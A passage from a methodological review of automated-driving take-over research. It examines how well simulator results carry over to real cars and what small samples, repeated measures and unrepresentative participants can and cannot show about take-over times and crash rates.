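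Wei and colleagues go too far in concluding that the simulator has absolute validity for the ratings that did not differ significantly. They measured effect size by dividing the z-score by the square root of the number of drivers, and called a value of around 0.3 medium. With 22 drivers and their significance threshold, a difference had to reach about 0.35 to count as significant. A medium difference could therefore count as a match, as the 0.32 difference in the rating of the lane-keeping system's performance did.

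For the three ratings that differed, the researchers claim relative validity because drivers who gave high scores in the car also tended to give high scores in the simulator. Unlike the Southampton correlation, this one compares each driver's own scores in the two settings. It could still arise partly because some people score generously and others strictly. Every driver also tested the real car first, and may have tried to keep their simulator scores consistent with their earlier ones.

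Drivers may also have given similar overall ratings for different reasons. In the simulator, their ratings of how far the car strayed over the line accounted for 42 percent of the variation in how safe the lane-departure system felt. In the real car, those ratings accounted for almost none of it. An engineer who reduced that distance in the simulator to make drivers feel safer might find that the change made no difference on the road. Such relationships are unstable with 22 drivers, but they are a reason to check more than the overall score.

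The results also come from experts judging a product, so they don't show how ordinary drivers would behave with it or whether those drivers would notice the same faults.

### Reviews of simulator validation

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covered 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving a real car on the road, using measures such as speed, lane position and number of errors. About half found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid.

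These proportions are a reason not to assume that a simulator is valid, but they are not the odds that a particular experiment will carry over, because the studies used different simulators and measured different things. Laboratories may also be less willing to publish evidence against their own equipment, which would make the true success rate lower.

The review is also only indirectly relevant to take-overs, because it mainly concerns manual driving. Albers describes validation studies of automated driving as scarce. One of the few examples in her thesis is an experiment on passenger comfort by Bellem and colleagues, who compared a test track with one moving-base simulator at two motion settings. The simulator was valid at only one setting, so a validation result may not hold even for the same simulator after its motion settings change.

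Counting "valid" studies is harder still because researchers use the term for different findings. Eriksson and colleagues used "relative validity" to mean that take-over times had a similar distribution in both settings. Albers used it to mean that the same display did better in both, and Wei and colleagues used it to mean that the same people gave high ratings in both. Only Albers's version helps a designer choose between two displays, and the UR:BAN experiments supported that version.

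In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues identified several influences on take-over time, such as whether the driver is holding a device, but the setting is not among them. They also examined simulator fidelity, according to slides by Martens and Zhang, but they do not list it as a consistent influence either.

The setting may still make a difference. The collection contains very few real-car studies to compare with the simulator studies, and the takeover requests in the real cars may have been less urgent.

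### What carries over, measure by measure

| Measure | Results in two settings | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Faster on the road in Southampton, with different controls. In Munich, faster on the track with a good display and slower with a bad one. No difference found with nine hidden-driver participants. | The order of two displays did, in one experiment. The number of seconds did not, and no single correction factor would fix it. |
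| Control after take-over | More braking in real cars, according to both Albers and Bourmaud and colleagues. | The choice of pedal or button does not carry over well. Nobody in these experiments compared how well people steered or how hard they braked. |
| Gaze | Similar share of time on the tablet in Munich, but more checks of the road in the hidden-driver car. | Probably the overall share of attention on a quiet track. The number of checks may not. |
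| Trust | Similar ratings in Munich. No fall from simulator to track for Hartwich and colleagues. | The average rating, roughly. Whether a simulator ranks systems correctly by trust is unknown. |
| Usability | Similar overall ratings, but a much smaller gap between good and bad displays on the track. Three detailed ratings differed for Wei and colleagues. | Overall impressions carry over better than details. High ratings can hide poor performance. |

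The largest gap in this evidence is how well drivers control the car after taking over, which matters most for whether they crash. Pipkorn's proposed experiment, with the same set-up in a simulator and on a track, would fill much of this gap. Testing two different warnings in each setting would also show whether researchers can use a simulator to identify which warning leads to safer steering and braking, not just which gets the fastest response.

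## What small samples can and cannot show

Some comparisons between settings depended on only nine or twelve people in a real car. Recent simulator experiments are often small too, even though they avoid the expense of running a real car. Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024), in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, studied 24 people who had to stop texting and take over. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, recruited 42 people but could analyse only 27. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 people in silent failures. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, used a vehicle-in-the-loop with 41 drivers to test a model that predicts how well people steer and brake just after a takeover.

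The table gives the number of people whose data each team could use.

| Setting | People in each study | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Wei and colleagues 22; Ch and colleagues 24; Eriksson and colleagues 26; Wan and colleagues 27; Bourmaud and colleagues 29; Gomaa and colleagues 29 and 37; Hartwich and colleagues 40; Wang and colleagues 48; Albers 52; Liang, Kästle and colleagues 57 | 29 |
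| Headset or vehicle-in-the-loop | Sun and colleagues 41; Berg 42; Ansar and Farooq 104 | 42 |
| Closed track | Bourmaud and colleagues 9; Pipkorn 17 and 76; Hartwich and colleagues 20; Wintersberger and colleagues 22; Wei and colleagues 22; Virginia Tech and Ford 34; Pipkorn and colleagues 48; DEKRA 49; Albers 61 | 28 |
| Public road, organised drives | Bazilinskyy and colleagues 8; Eriksson and colleagues 12; Fiorentino and colleagues 16 and 50; Witt and colleagues 18; Omozik and colleagues 27; Pipkorn 30; Schwindt-Drews and colleagues 30 | 22.5 |
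| Public road, daily driving | MIT-AVT 122; ADAS-TO 364 | – |

The typical track experiment had about as many participants as the typical simulator experiment, and the organised road drives had only slightly fewer. These studies are not a random selection, but sample sizes were similar in the much larger set of 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, nearly all from simulators. Those experiments had 35 participants on average. Many had about 20, and a few with more than 100 raised the average.

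A study's total sample size also doesn't show how few people were in each group. Wang and colleagues divided their 48 drivers among four displays and two lighting conditions, so each combination had about six drivers. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (2020), a review of in-car systems that respond to emotions, found that most experiments comparing separate groups had 15 to 20 people in each.

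### When nobody crashes

Suppose a fraction *p* of all drivers would crash in a given situation. The chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all avoid crashing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the usual one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the crash rate when none of the *n* drivers crashes.

| Drivers, none of whom crashed | Upper limit for the true crash rate |
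|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

On the Swedish test track, 17 drivers received the take-over request 9 seconds before the obstacle, and none crashed. That result is compatible with a true crash rate of about one in six. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take almost 3,000 drivers without a crash.

The 28 percent crash rate in assisted driving is also imprecise. With 21 crashes among 76 drivers, the 95 percent interval runs from about 19 to 39 percent.

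Small samples can still reveal large differences. Even if the true rate of failing to avoid the obstacle in assisted driving were only 19 percent, the chance that all 33 drivers with a take-over request would avoid it at that rate is about 1 in 1,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the two experiments, although they took place at different times with different people.

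Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Researchers would need about 130 drivers in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28 to 14 percent. If they split all 76 drivers into two groups of 38, their chance would be only about one in three.

In the experiment, keeping hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes, so requiring it does not make drivers safe. But the sample was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With 30 drivers under the requirement and 46 without it, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 17 percentage points lower with hands on the wheel to 25 points higher.

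### Fractions of a second

Zhang and colleagues call a difference of 1 second in average take-over time strong and one of 0.5 seconds moderate. The more drivers differ, the harder it is for an experiment to detect either. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues review, the standard deviation is typically around 1.2 seconds.

To detect a true difference *δ* between two separate groups, a study needs roughly 15.7 × *σ*²/*δ*² people in each group, where *σ* is the standard deviation. The factor 15.7 gives an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. With a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, detecting a 1-second difference takes about 24 people per group, and detecting a half-second difference takes about 92. Most experiments can therefore detect strong effects but will often miss moderate ones.

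Many design questions involve even smaller differences. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues that Liang and colleagues list, people talking on the phone took over in 2.56 seconds after a purely visual request and in 2.22 seconds when the car also used sound and vibration. Detecting a difference of that size between separate groups would take about 165 people in each.

Small experiments also overestimate the effects they find. With 12 people per group and the same standard deviation, a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 1 second. If the true difference is half a second, every significant result will be at least twice the true difference.

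An exaggerated result can then make the next experiment too small. *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, a study of brain responses to sounds, calculated its sample size from an earlier experiment with a very large effect of 1.8 standard deviations. The calculation gave a sample of four people. The researchers set a minimum of 16 because they had more conditions to compare, and they tested 18 students. If they had assumed an effect of half a standard deviation, the same calculation would have given about 27.

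The calculations also depend on how strongly each person's results in different conditions are assumed to correlate. *Evaluating longitudinal speed control dynamics approaching work zones*, a simulator study of warnings to drivers, reports a minimum sample of 28 people for a correlation of 0.50. With a correlation of 0.20, the minimum would be about 43, more than the 41 who took part.

Some sample-size calculations are wrong. *From "warning" to "guidance"*, a simulator study of motorway closures, gives a minimum of about 17 people, but the formula and values it prints give 43, so its 30 drivers would be too few. The researchers also chose 30 because comparable studies rarely have more, a practice that will keep samples small even when the calculated minimum is larger.

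### The slowest drivers

An average is relatively easy to estimate from a few people, but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, collision risk depends on the unusually slow responses, and a small sample may not include any slow drivers. Twelve randomly chosen drivers have a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of including at least one of the slowest 5 percent. With 30 drivers the chance is 79 percent, and with 59 it reaches 95 percent. A 95 percent chance of including someone from the slowest 1 percent requires 299 drivers.

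One slow driver is a poor basis for estimating how long slow drivers take to resume control. In the Southampton simulator, the slowest driver took 25.75 seconds, but replacing that person with someone else could have shortened the longest time by many seconds.

A rough calculation shows how much longer than average the slowest responses may be. Zhang and colleagues found that means were about 1.12 times as large as medians in the studies that reported both. If take-over times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, that ratio determines their relative spread. With an average of 2.72 seconds, the slowest 5 percent would take more than about 5.3 seconds and the slowest 1 percent more than about 7.4. About one driver in 70 would not take over within a 7-second time budget. Real distributions may have longer tails, as the Southampton times suggest.

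In the public-road study in Gothenburg, all 30 drivers switched off the automation within 10 seconds, the time the UN rule allows before the car begins a safe stop. Pipkorn takes this to support the 10-second limit, but with a sample this small, up to 9.5 percent of drivers could be slower, by the same formula as for crashes. On the test track, three of the 33 drivers with automation (9 percent) took 10 seconds or more, and the slowest time in her experiments was 11.6 seconds.

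Slow drivers also end up in one group or the other by chance. On the track, the three slowest all received the 18-second request. If the researchers had randomly assigned the same 33 people to the two groups again, there would have been about a 90% chance that at least one of the three received the 9-second request. That driver might then have crashed, unless the three were slow because they had more time.

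Researchers may also remove slow responses from the data. Drivers who never respond have no take-over time, so the published averages leave them out. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the averages too low. Wan and colleagues excluded "abnormal experimental responses" along with incomplete eye recordings. They say they based the exclusions on data quality, not on how people performed, but an unusually late response could come from either a recording fault or a slow driver whose behavior is important to a safety study. Reporting the results with and without such responses would show how much the exclusions change them.

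### Many take-overs from few people

Ch and colleagues had 24 people take over 18 times each in their first experiment, for a total of 432 take-overs. These provide much less information than 432 take-overs by different people would, because someone who is slow once will probably be slow again.

If *n* people each take over *m* times, and take-overs by the same person have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they provide as much information about the average driver as *nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) people who each take over once. If the correlation is 0.5, the 432 take-overs provide as much information as about 45 people who each take over once, and even unlimited repeats by the same participants would provide only as much as 48.

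Treating repeated take-overs as separate people makes results look too precise. The 30 Gothenburg drivers made 120 take-overs, each within 10 seconds. If 120 different people had made them, the upper limit on the share of drivers who take longer than 10 seconds would be 2.5 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

Linear mixed-effects models avoid this mistake by separating the variation between people from the variation within each person. *Steering through Time* (2026) uses them for data from repeated drives. Such a model still needs enough people to estimate how much they differ. *A perspective review on the role of engine sound in speed perception* says that in experiments on speed, more participants help with differences between people, while more trials help with passing changes in one person's attention.

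Repeated measurements are most useful when researchers compare conditions within the same person, as 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies did. A generally slow person will be slow with both warning sounds, so much of the difference between people cancels out. This design needs about (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people in total as a comparison of two separate groups, where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's times in the two conditions. If *ρ* is 0.5, detecting a half-second difference takes about 47 people instead of 184.

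Testing each participant in several conditions makes the takeover requests less surprising. Apart from the gain with practice, people take over about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request. Ch and colleagues issued each request after 60 seconds of texting, so participants could learn when to expect it. They varied the order of the conditions, but this protects the comparison only if practice helps equally in every condition.

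Each participant in Wang and colleagues' study experienced six silent failures, and only the first could surprise them. An experiment like this can compare displays for drivers who are already wary. To compare displays for unsuspecting drivers, researchers would have to use only the first failure, with about 12 people per display.

A reasonable compromise is to compare first responses between people and use later responses for comparisons within each person. The study then needs enough participants for the comparison of first responses alone, so collecting repeated responses reduces the number needed by less than it appears to.

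### Waiting for a real emergency

A small road study that waits for emergencies to occur naturally, instead of staging them, would rarely record one. Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency requiring a take-over occurs once every 10,000 kilometres. If 30 people drive 100 kilometres each, they cover 3,000 kilometres, and the expected number of emergencies is 0.3. The chance of recording none is about 74 percent.

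For a 95 percent chance of at least one emergency, the same 30 people would each have to drive about 1,000 kilometres. Researchers could still learn little from one emergency about how drivers generally respond. Collecting 260 emergencies, enough to compare crash rates between two groups of 130, would take about 2.6 million kilometres of driving, more than three times the distance in the MIT-AVT recordings.

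Comparing drivers who were reading with drivers who were watching the road would take even more events, because emergencies differ from one another. Very large collections of naturalistic driving data can provide enough events, but mostly for assisted driving.

### Who takes part

All of these limits assume that researchers draw their participants at random from the drivers they want to describe, which hardly any team does. The upper limit of 16 percent for the late-request group therefore strictly applies only to Volvo employees who had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year. Pipkorn and colleagues' participants were aged 22 to 56, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about retired drivers. Testing ten times as many employees would narrow the interval but would not extend the results to other drivers.

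Student samples skew young. The 24 people in Ch and colleagues' first experiment were just under 24 years old on average. Wang and colleagues' drivers were 23 to 42 and either owned a car with driver assistance or said they were familiar with such systems. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* reports that over 40 percent of the experiments it covers used students or company employees, and that most research took place near carmakers or specialised institutes.

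These habits can distort comparisons between settings. Zhang and colleagues found that studies in more advanced simulators tended to have older participants. They attribute this to universities using cheaper simulators and recruiting students, while companies use expensive ones and recruit middle-aged drivers. A difference in results between two simulators may therefore be partly due to the participants' ages.

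Zhang and colleagues suggest that age has no consistent effect on average take-over time because older drivers may compensate by being more cautious or less absorbed in the non-driving task. They also recommend testing people over 80, whom most studies leave out. The average could stay the same even if a few older drivers were much slower, and groups of 15 or 20 would probably be too small to show this.

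An unrepresentative sample does less harm when a study compares two warnings. If a sound helps almost everyone by a similar amount, a study of students can show that it helps. Such a study is much less useful for deciding how many seconds a car must give drivers to take over, because that depends on the slowest people who will use the car. Expert participants, such as the Dutch driving assessors, can identify problems that ordinary drivers would overlook, but their response times should not be the basis for the public's time limit either.

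### Bayesian estimates, pooled data and shared protocols

Pipkorn used Bayesian estimation in three of her five papers. This method combines the data with a prior, a statement of what seemed likely beforehand, and gives a range of possible effect sizes with a probability for each. Readers can then see whether a difference in speed is large enough to matter, whereas a conventional significance test encourages them to conclude that an effect either exists or does not.

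The prior can strongly influence the answer when the sample is small. If none of 17 drivers crashes, a prior that treats every crash rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 5 percent, with an upper limit of 15 percent. A researcher who gives earlier evidence the weight of 20 drivers, five of whom crashed, gets an average estimate of 14 percent from the same experiment. Both calculations are legitimate, and publishing them together shows how little can be concluded from the 17 drivers alone. Bayesian estimation makes uncertainty easier to see, but it can't make up for the absence of slow or elderly drivers from the sample.

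Meta-analysis increases the sample size by combining studies. Zhang and colleagues used this method to show that holding a device slows take-overs, although individual experiments had produced conflicting results about non-driving tasks. Their 4,556 participants should include about 228 from the slowest 5 percent, but the dataset has only an average or median for each condition, not individual response times. The researchers warn against using it to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget.

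Models trained on such data have the same limitation. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used 519 of the 520 values to train a model that predicts a group's average takeover time rather than the time one driver would need. The researchers dropped the remaining value, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. It came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it may have little relevance to emergencies, but without it the model had no training data for such a long time budget.

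Publishing the time of every take-over would solve part of this problem, and Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to do so. The public dataset TD2D, described in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, contains 500 simulator take-overs by 50 distracted drivers. Individual times would let researchers study the slow responses directly, but pooling simulator times would not make them equivalent to times measured on the road.

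Differences between laboratories are another obstacle. After Zhang and colleagues accounted for urgency, handheld devices and other known influences, at least three-quarters of the remaining variation lay between studies. Speed, the loudness of the takeover request and how researchers instructed participants could all contribute. Pooling data from thousands of people averages over these differences but doesn't explain them.

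Laboratories could reduce the problem of small samples by sharing protocols. Many teams already count a take-over as beginning when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10 percent. If laboratories also agreed on the hazard, the instructions and the time budget, five of them could each test 26 people per group and combine their results. That would give them the 130 people per group needed to detect a fall in the crash rate from 28 to 14 percent.

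Any weakness in a shared protocol also affects every study that uses it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier model that combined data from six simulator experiments, all with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. This similarity made the data easy to combine, but the results might not apply to other hazards. Laboratories would need to vary the event systematically and recruit beyond their own students and staff. Statistical weighting can correct for having too few older drivers in a sample, but only if the sample includes some.
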